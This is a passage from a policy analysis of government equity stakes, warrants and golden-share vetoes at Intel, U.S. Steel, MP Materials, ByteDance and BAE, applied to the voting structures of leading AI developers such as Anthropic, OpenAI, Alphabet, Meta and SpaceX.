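2. An attempt to end or unwind Intel's relationship with the US government, or otherwise do it serious harm.
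3. Anything that would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrants.

The first and third exceptions protect only the deal itself. The second is broader, because the government is also a customer. If shareholders were voting on a merger with a company that planned to stop making chips for the military, Commerce could reasonably claim that it was free to vote as it chose. But none of the exceptions mentions keeping factories in the United States, which was the main reason for supporting Intel. The board can also delay or close a plant without a shareholder vote, and the government has no right to information that would warn it in advance, such as the monthly reports GM gave the Treasury.

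A promise to vote with the board favors the board. If every Intel shareholder voted, the board's opponents would need 53 percent of the votes not held by the government to win. Under the proportional voting that applied to most matters at GM, they would need only half.

Paisner argues that this gave Intel's directors a personal reason to approve the deal, because it made them harder to remove. He says they could have issued nonvoting stock instead. The directors' advantage is small, at 5.8 percent of the votes, but he is right that nonvoting stock would have made the government just as passive without strengthening the board. Intel itself warned in its filing that the clause would reduce other stockholders' influence over the choice of directors.

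### The warrants as a penalty

The government's warrants allow it to buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each until August 2030, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent. That business runs Intel's chip factories, and outside customers provided only $293 million of its $5.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Intel can settle the warrants in cash or shares without taking any money from the government. In cash, it would owe the difference between the market price and $20 on each of the 240.5 million shares:

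| Intel's share price | Cost of triggering the warrants | Percentage of Intel's market value |
|---|---|---|
| $20 or less | Nothing | 0 |
| About $25 (August 2025) | $1.2 billion | 1.0 |
| About $55 (November 6, 2026) | $8.4 billion | 3.0 |
| About $141 (record close, June 22, 2026) | $29.1 billion | 4.1 |

At $55, the cost would be $1.67 a share. The government would bear some of it through the shares it already owns, leaving about $7.9 billion for the other holders. This assumes the sale would not move the share price.

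The warrants give the government no power to stop a sale, so Intel's board could sell the foundry and accept the cost. If Intel chose to settle in shares, it would issue about 153 million at the November price, raising the government's share of the votes from 5.8 to about 8.5 percent, but only after the sale. The voting promise also covers shares issued under the warrants, so Commerce would have to cast most of its new votes for the board.

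A good offer for the foundry could easily outweigh the penalty for selling it. The foundry had an operating loss of $4.5 billion in the first half of 2026, and at $55 a share the penalty roughly equals one year of losses at that rate. Intel could not expect to save the whole amount by selling, because it would still need someone to make its chips.

The bigger flaw is that the penalty shrinks when the share price falls. Intel is most likely to sell its factories when it is in trouble, and at a share price of $20 it could do so without penalty. A fixed penalty would not have this weakness. The warrants also do not stop Intel from selling up to 49 percent of the business, closing factories it owns or declining to build new ones. Intel does not expect the warrants to become exercisable.

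### The grant conditions the government gave up

Intel's original grant agreement, signed in November 2024, gave Commerce no shares but substantial leverage. It covered projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, and Commerce paid as Intel reached construction milestones. The two sides amended the agreement on the day the share deal closed, and Intel listed the changes in another filing.

| Subject | Original grant | After the share deal |
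|---|---|---|
| Building the factories | Payments depended on milestones; Commerce could withhold or cancel money if Intel missed a completion deadline | No milestones |
| Sharing profits | Commerce received part of a project's cash flow above a set threshold | Commerce gains only through its shares |
| Workforce policies | Specific requirements | Only what the law requires |
| Expansion and joint research abroad | Restrictions under the CHIPS Act | Still restricted |
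| Dividends and share buybacks | Intel could not use grant money for them | Still prohibited |

Intel said the deal also eliminated the clawback on the $2.2 billion it had already received, to create "permanency of capital". The government can still seek repayment if Intel breaks the remaining rules, such as limits on expanding in certain countries or on a change of control involving prohibited foreign buyers.

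A letter of September 3, 2025, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), complained that Trump had given Intel the money with "no meaningful strings attached". Some rules survived, but the deal dropped the most useful ones, the milestones that had tied federal money to particular factories. The government now gains if Intel's shares rise for any reason, including cutbacks in construction. In July 2025, a month before the deal, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had announced that the company was slowing work in Ohio to match demand. Under the original terms, Intel could have lost part of the grant if the delay was long enough.

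The old conditions would not have been easy to enforce, however. Intel lost about $19 billion in 2024, and withholding money from a struggling company might have delayed its factories even more. The government could have relaxed the deadlines in return for shares and kept the rest of the agreement. Instead it gave up the conditions most closely connected to its purpose and settled for a penalty if Intel sold the foundry.

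Secure Enclave is the main exception, because Intel still has to perform under that program to be paid. By late June 2026, it had received only about $315 million of the $3.175 billion. The government has more influence over this work than its shares give it, because it is a customer that still has most of the money to pay.

### The risks Intel listed

Intel told investors about several problems that a government shareholder could cause, apart from the legal challenge:

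- Sales outside the United States were 76 percent of its revenue in 2024, and other countries might apply their foreign-subsidy laws or impose new restrictions.
- Other governments that gave it grants might ask for shares instead, or refuse further support.
- Potential partners or buyers might be less willing to make a deal with a company partly owned by the US government.
- Grants would have reduced its future operating costs, but money received for shares does not.
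- The government's interests might differ from those of other shareholders, and it has substantial power over the laws and regulations that affect Intel.

The last risk differs most from any that a private investor could create. However passive the share agreement makes the government as a shareholder, it also controls Intel's export licenses, so Intel cannot ignore it as it could a private fund with 6 percent of the votes and a promise to support the board.

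There is no obvious sign yet that foreign customers have turned away from Intel. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $16.5 billion. But total revenue could hide lost sales in particular countries, and the lost deals Intel warned about would be hard to observe.

### Intel's recovery and fall

Intel's shares rose from about $25 at the time of the agreement to about $141 on June 22, 2026, then lost about 60 percent by November 6. They fell as much as 30.3 percent on October 30, according to Europa Press's *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). The day before, Intel had forecast lower fourth-quarter revenue and a drop in its gross margin from 43 percent to about 37 percent.

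The stake probably explains little of the rise in Intel's share price. Demand for AI data centers was lifting the whole industry, and Intel's revenue from data centers and AI was 78 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Insider Monkey's *Intel (INTC) Tripled This Year* reported that Intel's shares nearly tripled in 2026, while the main index of chip stocks rose almost 75 percent. A large part of Intel's gain was therefore common to the sector.

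In October 2025, TipRanks reported Intel's finance chief as saying that the government's early payments, along with investments by Nvidia and SoftBank, had strengthened the company's balance sheet. That is evidence that paying sooner helped, but Commerce could have done so without becoming a shareholder. The deal may also have reassured private investors that the government would not let Intel fail, but nobody has isolated that effect.

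Commerce could not sell any of its shares for the first year. Since August 27, 2026, it has been able to sell those it has received, but only in broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks spread the shares among many investors. It therefore cannot influence Intel's board by threatening to sell the whole stake to one rival or activist investor. In November, Phillips still counted all 433.3 million shares as the government's, including those in escrow, which suggests that the government had not sold any. The 290 million shares it had received by late June were worth about $16 billion at the November price.

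### Influence without votes

The clearest case of government pressure on Intel's management came before the government owned any shares, so the stake cannot explain it. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded Tan's resignation over his business ties to China. They met at the White House four days later, and Tan kept his job. Trump later said that Tan had arrived "wanting to keep his job" and had ended up giving the United States $10 billion. Trump's account suggests that his public attack helped produce the stake, though Intel's board might dispute that.

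The agreement gave the government no say over how Intel invested either. In April 2026, Intel spent $14.2 billion to buy back the investment firm Apollo's 49 percent interest in an Irish factory, well above the $8.87 billion the government had promised for its Intel shares. The purchase may have made commercial sense, since Intel now owns the whole plant. But to direct Intel's capital toward domestic factories, the government would have needed a right to approve large investments.

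Government help with customers is more plausible, but much harder to trace to the government's shares. During the talks in August 2025, a Commerce lawyer told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers, according to Stan. The lawyer also said that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. On June 18, 2026, Trump announced that Apple had agreed to buy chips from Intel, and Intel's stock rose (Wheatley, 2026, *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel*). The stock's record close came four days later.

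Trump's announcement does not prove that the government persuaded Apple, or even that the companies had a final contract. If the government pressured Apple, it could have used tariffs, which do not depend on owning part of Intel. The stake did give the administration a financial reason to promote Intel over other chipmakers, which could affect competitors even if Intel's decisions never changed.

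Intel's foundry revenue from outside customers grew from $22 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $293 million a year later. Some of that increase is probably a change in accounting. In September 2025, Intel sold a majority of Altera, a chip business that had been buying from Intel's factories, so Altera's orders would have started to count as outside sales.

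## Taking a veto instead of a majority: golden shares and consent rights

The US government owns one share of U.S. Steel, and Nippon Steel of Japan owns the rest. According to the law firm Cravath, the share brings no economic benefit and the government cannot sell it. But U.S. Steel needs written consent from President Trump or his designee before it closes a mill, buys an American competitor or cuts its prices too far. Intel's warrants only make selling its foundry more expensive, whereas this share lets the government forbid the sale of a mill.

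### How the government got the share

Nippon Steel announced its offer for U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds, and Trump had promised during his campaign to do the same. In June 2025, Trump approved it after the companies signed a national security agreement that provided for the golden share. Nippon completed the purchase on June 18 for nearly $15 billion. The government received its share in exchange for its approval and paid nothing for it.

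The legal authority for the share was Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which is separate from the power the Defense Department appears to have used for its equity deals. Section 721 lets the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments, review foreign purchases of American businesses and set conditions on them. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that the share "stands on solid legal ground". Courts cannot review the president's finding that a purchase threatens national security, and although they can review the terms of an agreement, the statute allows any condition that resolves the threat. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, and a 2014 appeals court ruling entitles it to see and rebut the unclassified evidence against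 it.

That argument is persuasive for a foreign takeover, but it does not help a government that wants a veto over an American-owned AI developer with no foreign buyer. CFIUS can also review some minority investments in sensitive technology, so a developer raising money from a foreign state fund might face conditions, though it could avoid them by turning the investor away.

### What U.S. Steel cannot do alone

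Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the consent clause from the charter that U.S. Steel adopted in June 2025.

| Action that needs consent | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Amending the charter | Changes the security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | None |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investments | Depends on the company getting permits quickly |
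| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works in Illinois | Ends June 18, 2027; exempts temporary idling and events outside the company's control |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Ends June 18, 2035; same exemptions |
| Failing to follow the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Making a material acquisition of a US business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None |
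| Letting average spot prices fall below 85 percent of a benchmark | Uses six-month averages |
| Accepting direct financial help from the Japanese government | Exempts commercial loans from state lenders and aid for research in Japan |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | Ends June 18, 2030 |
| Materially changing how it sources raw materials and steel in the US | Exempts changes intended to benefit the company or its customers |

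The last exception leaves the rule with almost no effect, because companies rarely change suppliers in order to harm themselves. The price rule is much stricter. If the benchmark averages $800 a ton over six months, U.S. Steel's average price cannot fall below $680 without consent, even if the company is losing customers to a cheaper rival.

Anything the company does without the required consent is "null and void ab initio", meaning that the law treats it as never having happened. This remedy is strong against a merger or a charter amendment but weaker against a physical act. A court can cancel the sale of a mill, but voiding U.S. Steel's decision to shut down a furnace would not restart it. Similarly, the same clause at an AI developer could not bring back model weights that the company had already published.

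U.S. Steel's summary of the government's rights, which the law firm Weil reproduces, includes a veto on moving production or jobs abroad, but the list in the June charter does not. The veto may be in the security agreement, which the parties have not published. If it is only there, moving jobs abroad would break the agreement but would not be void under the charter.

### Who gives consent

The charter names Donald Trump personally. While he is president, he or his designee holds the consent rights, which go to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. The White House said the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) pointed out that the charter's wording is specific to Trump.

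In November 2025, Trump used his rights as holder of the share to designate William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*). He also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the one board seat that the share controls. The letter cites a sixth version of the charter, and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* calls the June version the fifth, so the consent list may have changed since June.

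The companies had said the government would appoint an "independent" director. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but he is a government employee, and the Obama administration's principles kept government employees off GM's board. AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) shows that U. S. Steel's board already had seven members in July 2025, so his seat mainly helps the government learn about decisions while it still has time to veto them.

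### Granite City

The government did not yet have a director at U.S. Steel when it first intervened there. In early September 2025, the company told the 800 workers at Granite City Works that the plant would stop processing steel in November but that they would still be paid. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive, David Burritt, and said he would not allow the plan and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days.

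The Harvard article describes this as a veto, but the White House credited only "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press's *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel's decision to stop processing steel*. U.S. Steel would not discuss that claim and said it was complying fully with the agreement. It had at least an arguable case that its plan was allowed, because the charter exempts temporary idling and a plant with all its workers on the payroll is not obviously closed. The threat settled the matter within days, although lawyers could have disputed the point for months.

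The episode is good evidence that the government can stop a closure, but not that it can make a plant produce more. U.S. Steel had idled Granite City's last working blast furnace in 2023, and nothing in the June charter required the company to relight it. The company restarted one of the plant's two furnaces in March 2026, after hiring about 400 people, but attributed the decision to customer demand (U.S. Steel, 2026).

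The Harvard article considers flexibility a major advantage of golden shares. An ordinary CFIUS agreement usually sets fixed prohibitions, whereas a company can try to persuade the government not to use a veto. But officials can also ask for something unrelated in return for not using it. The article also argues that the share obliges the company to act loyally toward the government as a stockholder. That argument is weaker, since U.S. Steel kept Granite City running after a threat, which does not suggest loyalty.

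### MP Materials: a contract instead of a veto

The Defense Department used money to influence MP Materials, the only US company that mines rare earths. Its July 2025 deal had several parts:

- It agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, convertible into common stock at $30.03 a share, and received a warrant to buy more shares at the same initial price, according to Magnetics Magazine.
- It promised a $150 million loan.
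- It guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, a material used in powerful magnets.
- It promised to buy all the magnets from a new factory for ten years and guaranteed earnings of $140 million a year, rising by 2 percent annually, according to Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* (2026).

Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) reported that the 15 percent stake would make the government MP's largest shareholder. Even so, MP depends much more on its government contracts than on the government's goodwill as a shareholder. The government guarantees MP a price of $110 a kilogram, so it owes the company $40 a kilogram when the market price is $70. Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reported that this guarantee brought in $51 million for the quarter, more than MP's adjusted earnings before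 interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, which were $39.2 million. At that rate, the payments would exceed the $400 million investment in about two years.

However, a price floor is a promise by the government, so it gives the Department of Defense leverage only if the contract lets the department stop paying when MP Materials breaks a condition. The purchase commitment gives the department more control, because the buyer of a factory's whole output decides where it goes. The shares mainly let taxpayers recover some of the value that the guarantees create. The deal also includes profit sharing (Kannan, Handler and Lange, *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, 2025).

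MP stopped selling to China in the month of the deal. The price floor made it easier for MP to afford this, whether or not the government asked it to stop. An AI developer with millions of private customers would depend much less on a federal contract.

### China's 1 percent stakes

China's government has taken small stakes, called "special management shares", in units of several internet companies. The best-known is in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok and is one of China's leading AI developers. In April 2021, the subsidiary sold a 1 percent stake to a company with three state owners. BNN Bloomberg (2021) identified them as a fund controlled by China's internet regulator, the national broadcaster and the investment arm of Beijing's city government.

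The state paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That would value the whole subsidiary at only $31 million, which was clearly not a market price, since the South China Morning Post reported that the subsidiary was responsible for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the news app Jinri Toutiao.

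The new shareholder could name one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose a government official, Wu Shugang. His powers are less certain, though The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Financial Times report that he has a say over business strategy. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to the NZ Herald. ByteDance may not have agreed to all of these terms, and the newspaper says the government's rights in many of these deals are unclear. It also reports that a fund set up by China's internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over content on a video service and a web browser.

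A director who holds one of three board seats cannot normally block a majority decision. A veto would need a special clause in the subsidiary's articles or a separate agreement, and a board seat is not proof that either exists. Sayari, which sells corporate data, nevertheless uses the words "1% ownership stake. 100% veto power." to advertise its research on these stakes.

The best scholarly evidence addresses a different question, whether a state stake protects a company from regulators. Zhang (2022) concludes in *China's golden tech grab* that it does not. China's internet regulator had an indirect stake in Full Truck Alliance, a trucking platform, but still subjected it to a surprise cybersecurity review two weeks after it listed in New York.

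None of this shows how state directors vote. Board meetings are private, and Chinese regulators can demand compliance even from companies in which the state owns no shares. If Douyin removes a video, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because of Wu, a regulator or its own caution. The ByteDance stake is good evidence that a state can get a board seat at an AI developer for almost nothing, but it tells us little about what the seat achieves.

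### Britain's share in BAE Systems

The British government has a much narrower golden share in the defense company BAE Systems. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) cites this share as a typical example. It dates from 1985, when the government sold its remaining ordinary shares in BAE's predecessor, British Aerospace, but kept a special share with a face value of £1. BAE needs the government's consent to change certain articles of its constitution. Those articles prevent foreign investors from holding more than 15 percent of the votes, alone or acting together, and require a British chief executive and a majority of British directors.

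This veto protects a few permanent rules, so officials do not have to review business decisions as they come up. It therefore takes little work to administer and leaves little to bargain over. It suits a government worried about who controls a company, but it gives Britain no say over which factories BAE closes or which weapons it develops.

### Drafting a veto

U.S. Steel's charter lists the decisions that need government consent, and the company can make any others on its own. The United Steelworkers union feared that Nippon would move work to non-union plants, and Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that the golden share does not prevent this. A general veto over anything harmful to national security would cover more, but the company could not know in advance which decisions needed consent. Trump's order approving the purchase, *Regarding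 the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), separately reserves his authority to issue any further orders he judges necessary for national security, so U.S. Steel could receive a new order even if it complied with every item on the list.

A veto normally preserves the status quo, but careful drafting can make it almost a power to command. U.S. Steel needs consent to "fail to follow" the government's recommendations on trade actions, so in practice it must follow them. The veto on reducing or delaying investment obliges the company to spend the $11 billion that Nippon promised. This works only if the government can describe what it wants beforehand, or if the charter names someone whose later instructions count. It also leaves the company less able to adapt. Labor experts told Bloomberg Law, whose article Portside republished, that these constraints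 could make U.S. Steel more reluctant to agree to higher wages.

Time limits make a veto easier for a company to accept, but they also let the company wait until the veto expires. Lutnick called the U.S. Steel share "perpetual", yet its protection for Granite City ends in June 2027 and for other plants in 2035. After 2035, the government could still stop the company from changing its name but not from closing its mills. When no one can predict how long a veto will be needed, it would be better to end it when a condition is met, such as another supplier opening, than on a fixed date.

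How predictable a veto is depends on who holds it. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Bloomberg Law that the U.S. Steel share would give the union significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but is otherwise "a wild card". Under later presidents, U.S. Steel will need the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. If that means both must agree, either can block an action alone. The consent clause also sets no deadline for an answer, so an official can stop a decision by not replying. A deadline would fix this, but the charter should specify whether missing it counts as consent or refusal.

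The holder also has to find out about a decision in time to veto it. Yin Ranran, a lawyer quoted by Caixin Global (2026), says golden shares give regulators access to sensitive information as well as leverage. A government is safer writing that access into the terms, and requiring the company to give notice before it acts, than relying on one director or the news.

A veto can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. ByteDance negotiated to sell the state a stake in its Chinese subsidiary instead of the holding company, which also owns overseas businesses such as TikTok. Wu's seat therefore gives him no formal vote on the holding company's decisions.

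The same problem could arise at Northgate, the hypothetical company from earlier sections. Suppose its charter bars it from closing its laboratory without the government's consent. The founders set up a second company, license Northgate's technology to it and hire away most of the researchers. This does not break the charter, because Northgate's laboratory is still open, with six people in it.

To prevent this, the veto would have to cover Northgate's subsidiaries and any transfer of its technology, equipment or key staff. Even that would not bind a separate company the founders own directly, because a charter governs only the company that adopts it. The founders would have to sign a contract themselves, as Nippon Steel did when it joined U.S. Steel's security agreement, and promise that any new company doing the same work would accept the same veto.

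## Counting the votes at today's AI developers

Ordinary shareholders don't control any of the five leading American AI developers, so a government that wants a veto has to get it from whoever does. Even if the government bought every share that outside investors own in Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX (which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026), it could not choose most of that company's directors.

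### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, three of which have no economic value.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A shares |
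| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers almost everything that shareholders decide. It also elects three of the seven directors, while the trust elects the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders' share always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to win it alone, no matter how many new Class A shares Anthropic issues.

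Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company published its prospectus. The trustees appoint new members to renewable one-year terms. The government appoints none of them, whereas the New York Fed appointed the trustees at AIG. One of Anthropic's four trustees, Ben Bernanke, chaired the Federal Reserve when it lent to AIG. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their power lies mainly in choosing directors.

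### What a stake in Anthropic would cost

The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Ten percent of the company would therefore have cost about $175 billion. But around a third of the stock has no votes, so a tenth of the Class A votes would have been cheaper:

- The shares closed 17 percent above the $83 offer price, at about $97. At that price, $1.75 trillion is about 18 billion shares.
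- Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent. If all of it is Class N, as Zinner's account implies, they have about 5 billion nonvoting shares.
- Anthropic put another 847 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.
- Six other companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought about $16 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering. At the offer price, that is about 190 million shares.
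- This leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. A tenth of them would have cost $117 billion.

| Purchase | Cost at $97 a share | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Class A | $117 billion | 5.0% |
| $175 billion of Class A | $175 billion | 7.5% |
| Half of Class A | $580 billion | 25% |
| All of Class A | $1.17 trillion | 49.9% |

None of these purchases would let the government elect a director against the founders' wishes. They would also cost more in practice, because buying on this scale would push up the share price. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. If they refused to sell, the government could not complete the last purchase and could reach only about 43 percent of the general vote.

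Shares in the public offering carried little voting power for their price. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares. A buyer of the whole offering, the largest on record, would have paid $93.5 billion for 4.7 percent of the general vote.

A large minority holder can often block a merger because some shareholders do not vote. That does not work at Anthropic, because the founders' share carries a majority of the total voting power. Once the board has proposed a merger or a charter amendment, that share's votes are enough to pass it, unless another class has a separate vote.

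A government can gain votes by buying Class N stock, because the stock generally converts into Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake to the government for about $255 billion, the government would have 18 percent of an enlarged Class A and 9 percent of the general vote.

### When the founders' share stops deciding

Class A shares would count for more in two situations. If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share generally follows the split among Class A votes. A government with a tenth of Class A would then have a full tenth of the voting weight, and one with more than half could decide the result. The founders' share also ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class A would then elect three directors alone, but the trust would still elect four, because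 its share does not expire.

The security of the trust's power depends on which charter applies. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), explains that before the offering, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class A investors are not part of that combination. Anthropic's employees, whose Class E shares are worth nothing, would therefore have more say over the trust's future than a government that had spent $117 billion on Class A shares.

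The most valuable votes at Anthropic belong to its trustees and are not for sale. The trustees choose their fellow trustees and four of the seven directors, and three of the four current trustees make a majority. If they appointed three trustees whom the government trusted, those three could shape the board more than $1.17 trillion of Class A stock could. But they would have no obligation to the government, and it would have no right to replace them.

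### OpenAI: what 5 percent would add

OpenAI is still private, so its votes are hard to count exactly, but it has disclosed who appoints its board. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a for-profit company under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the terms it announced then, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

The foundation owned about 26 percent of the company after the reorganization, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent. Its control of the board comes from special rights, so it does not shrink when OpenAI issues more shares. If OpenAI donated new shares to the government, as it reportedly offered to do, the arithmetic would be as follows:

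- For the government to own 5 percent of the enlarged company, OpenAI must issue 5 new shares for every 95 that exist.
- Every other holder's percentage falls by a twentieth. A 26 percent holding becomes 24.7 percent.
- The foundation still appoints every director, and the government appoints none.

The shares might carry votes on mergers and charter amendments, but the published accounts of the offer do not specify this. Even if the shares carry such votes, 5 percent would matter only in a close vote, and the foundation's directors would decide whether to hold one. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the foundation as a charity, already have a better position. Without needing shares, they obtained commitments about the foundation's control and about safety before they let the 2025 reorganization proceed.

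OpenAI wanted its competitors to give 5 percent as well. At Anthropic, the result would depend on the class:

| Form of a 5 percent donation by Anthropic | Value at the first-day price | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| New Class A shares | $87.5 billion | 3.7% |
| New Class N shares | $87.5 billion | 0 |

The Class A figure is below 5 percent because the founders' share receives 50.1 percent of the votes before the rest are divided. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about the government's votes from an announcement that it had received "5 percent of every AI company."

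### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

The other three developers belong to larger companies, each with one or two dominant shareholders. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, Elon Musk owned about 42 percent of its stock and had about 79 percent of the votes, enough to elect the whole board. SpaceX is a Texas company, and his votes also exceeded the two-thirds that Texas law normally requires to amend a charter.

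Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, is a Delaware company (*Certificate of Incorporation*). Its Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Class B and together have slightly more than half the votes. Neither has a majority alone, so a government with a large Class A holding could decide the result if the two founders disagreed. Almost half of Alphabet's stock is Class C, which would give the government a share of the profits but no votes.

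Meta has the same arrangement without the nonvoting class. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of the shares but holds about 61 percent of the votes, because nearly all of his shares are Class B.

| Company | Who can elect most of the board | Their share of the votes | What a tenth of the remaining votes gives the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust | Separate right to four of seven seats; the founders have 50.1% of the general vote | 5.0% of the general vote |
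| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Separate right to every seat | No directors |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% before the public offering | About 2% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Slightly over 50% | Almost 5% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 4% |

The government could not get around this by buying the founders' shares. At Alphabet and Meta, Class B stock generally becomes Class A when its owner sells it, so a founder would lose ten votes for each share sold and the government would gain only one.

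A stake in any of these three companies would also be an expensive way to reach its AI business, because most of the government's money would go into search advertising, social networks, rockets or satellites.

### Half of every class: the Sanders bill

The Sanders bill (S. 4825) is the only 2026 proposal that could change who controls these companies. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes the bill's tax as "50% of all outstanding equity interests", which could mean one new share for every two existing shares.

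The U.S. Senate text rules out this reading, because the Treasury must hold 50 percent immediately after the company has paid. In general, if the government is to own a fraction *s* of the enlarged company, the number of new shares for each existing share is *s* / (1 − *s*):

| Government's final share | New shares for every 100 existing shares |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 |
| 33.3% | 50 |
| 50% | 100 |
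| 60% | 150 |

The last row of the table shows the effect of a penalty clause. A company that underpays the tax owes enough additional shares to bring the government to 60 percent, so a small mistake in counting shares could turn the government from an equal partner into a majority owner.

The government's half of the votes could also become a majority. New share issues would not dilute its stake, because the company would have to give it one new share for every share issued to employees or investors. But the bill has no corresponding rule for buybacks. If the government and private investors own 100 shares each and the company buys back 10 of the private shares, the government then owns 100 of 190, or 52.6 percent. A company that wanted to keep the votes even would have to stop buying back stock from private holders.

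#### Whether the tax reaches the special shares

Half of Anthropic's Class A and Class N stock would give the government only a quarter of the general vote, and the founders and trust would still choose every director. Government control therefore depends on whether the tax also applies to the founders' single share and the trust's single share.

On the most natural reading, the bill would require Anthropic to create a second Class F share and a second Class T share for the Treasury. The company must pay "in exact proportion of the outstanding equity interests (including by class of interest)", and the bill defines a corporation's equity interests as its stock, with no exception for stock without economic value. The bill also overrides any limit in the charter on the number of shares and any requirement to get approval for issuing them.

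The registration statement gives Class F an "aggregate number of votes" equal to 50.1 percent, which suggests that two shares would split that amount. The general vote would then divide like this:

| Holder | From Class F | From Class A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 25.05% | 24.95% | 50.0% |
| Co-founders | 25.05% | About 3.5% | About 28.5% |
| Other Class A holders | 0 | About 21.5% | About 21.5% |

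The government would have exactly half the general vote. Because some small investors never vote, it would probably win all three seats that this vote fills.

The trust's four seats would be different, because that class would have only two votes, one held by the trust and one by the government. If they disagreed, no candidate would be elected. Under Delaware law, directors stay in office until shareholders elect their successors, so the trust's existing directors would keep their seats. A Delaware court can appoint a custodian when shareholders are too divided to replace directors whose terms have ended, which gives each side a reason to compromise. Until the deadlock ended, the board would most likely have three government directors and four from the trust.

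Under the same reading, the government gets half of the employees' Class E shares. The government could then probably stop the founders and employees from overruling the trust, because the employees' class could not reach a majority without the government's votes.

A company could also get around the bill. The bill overrides charter limits on issuing shares, but it does not expressly override clauses that make a share's votes depend on who holds it. A charter could provide that Class F stock has no votes unless a founder owns it. The founders could also replace their special share with a contract with the company that gives them a veto over the same decisions, and the tax would not apply because a contract is not stock. The tax would start 90 days after the bill became law, so companies would have time to make these changes. The bill lets the Treasury write regulations, but Congress could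 prevent much of the argument over these arrangements by taxing "any right to elect directors or approve corporate decisions" along with the stock.

At OpenAI, too, the government's power to choose directors would depend on how the foundation holds its right to appoint them. If that right belongs to a class of shares, the government would get half of the class and could deadlock the elections. If the charter or a contract gives the right to the foundation by name, the government could own half the stock without being able to appoint any directors.

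#### The board seats in the press reports

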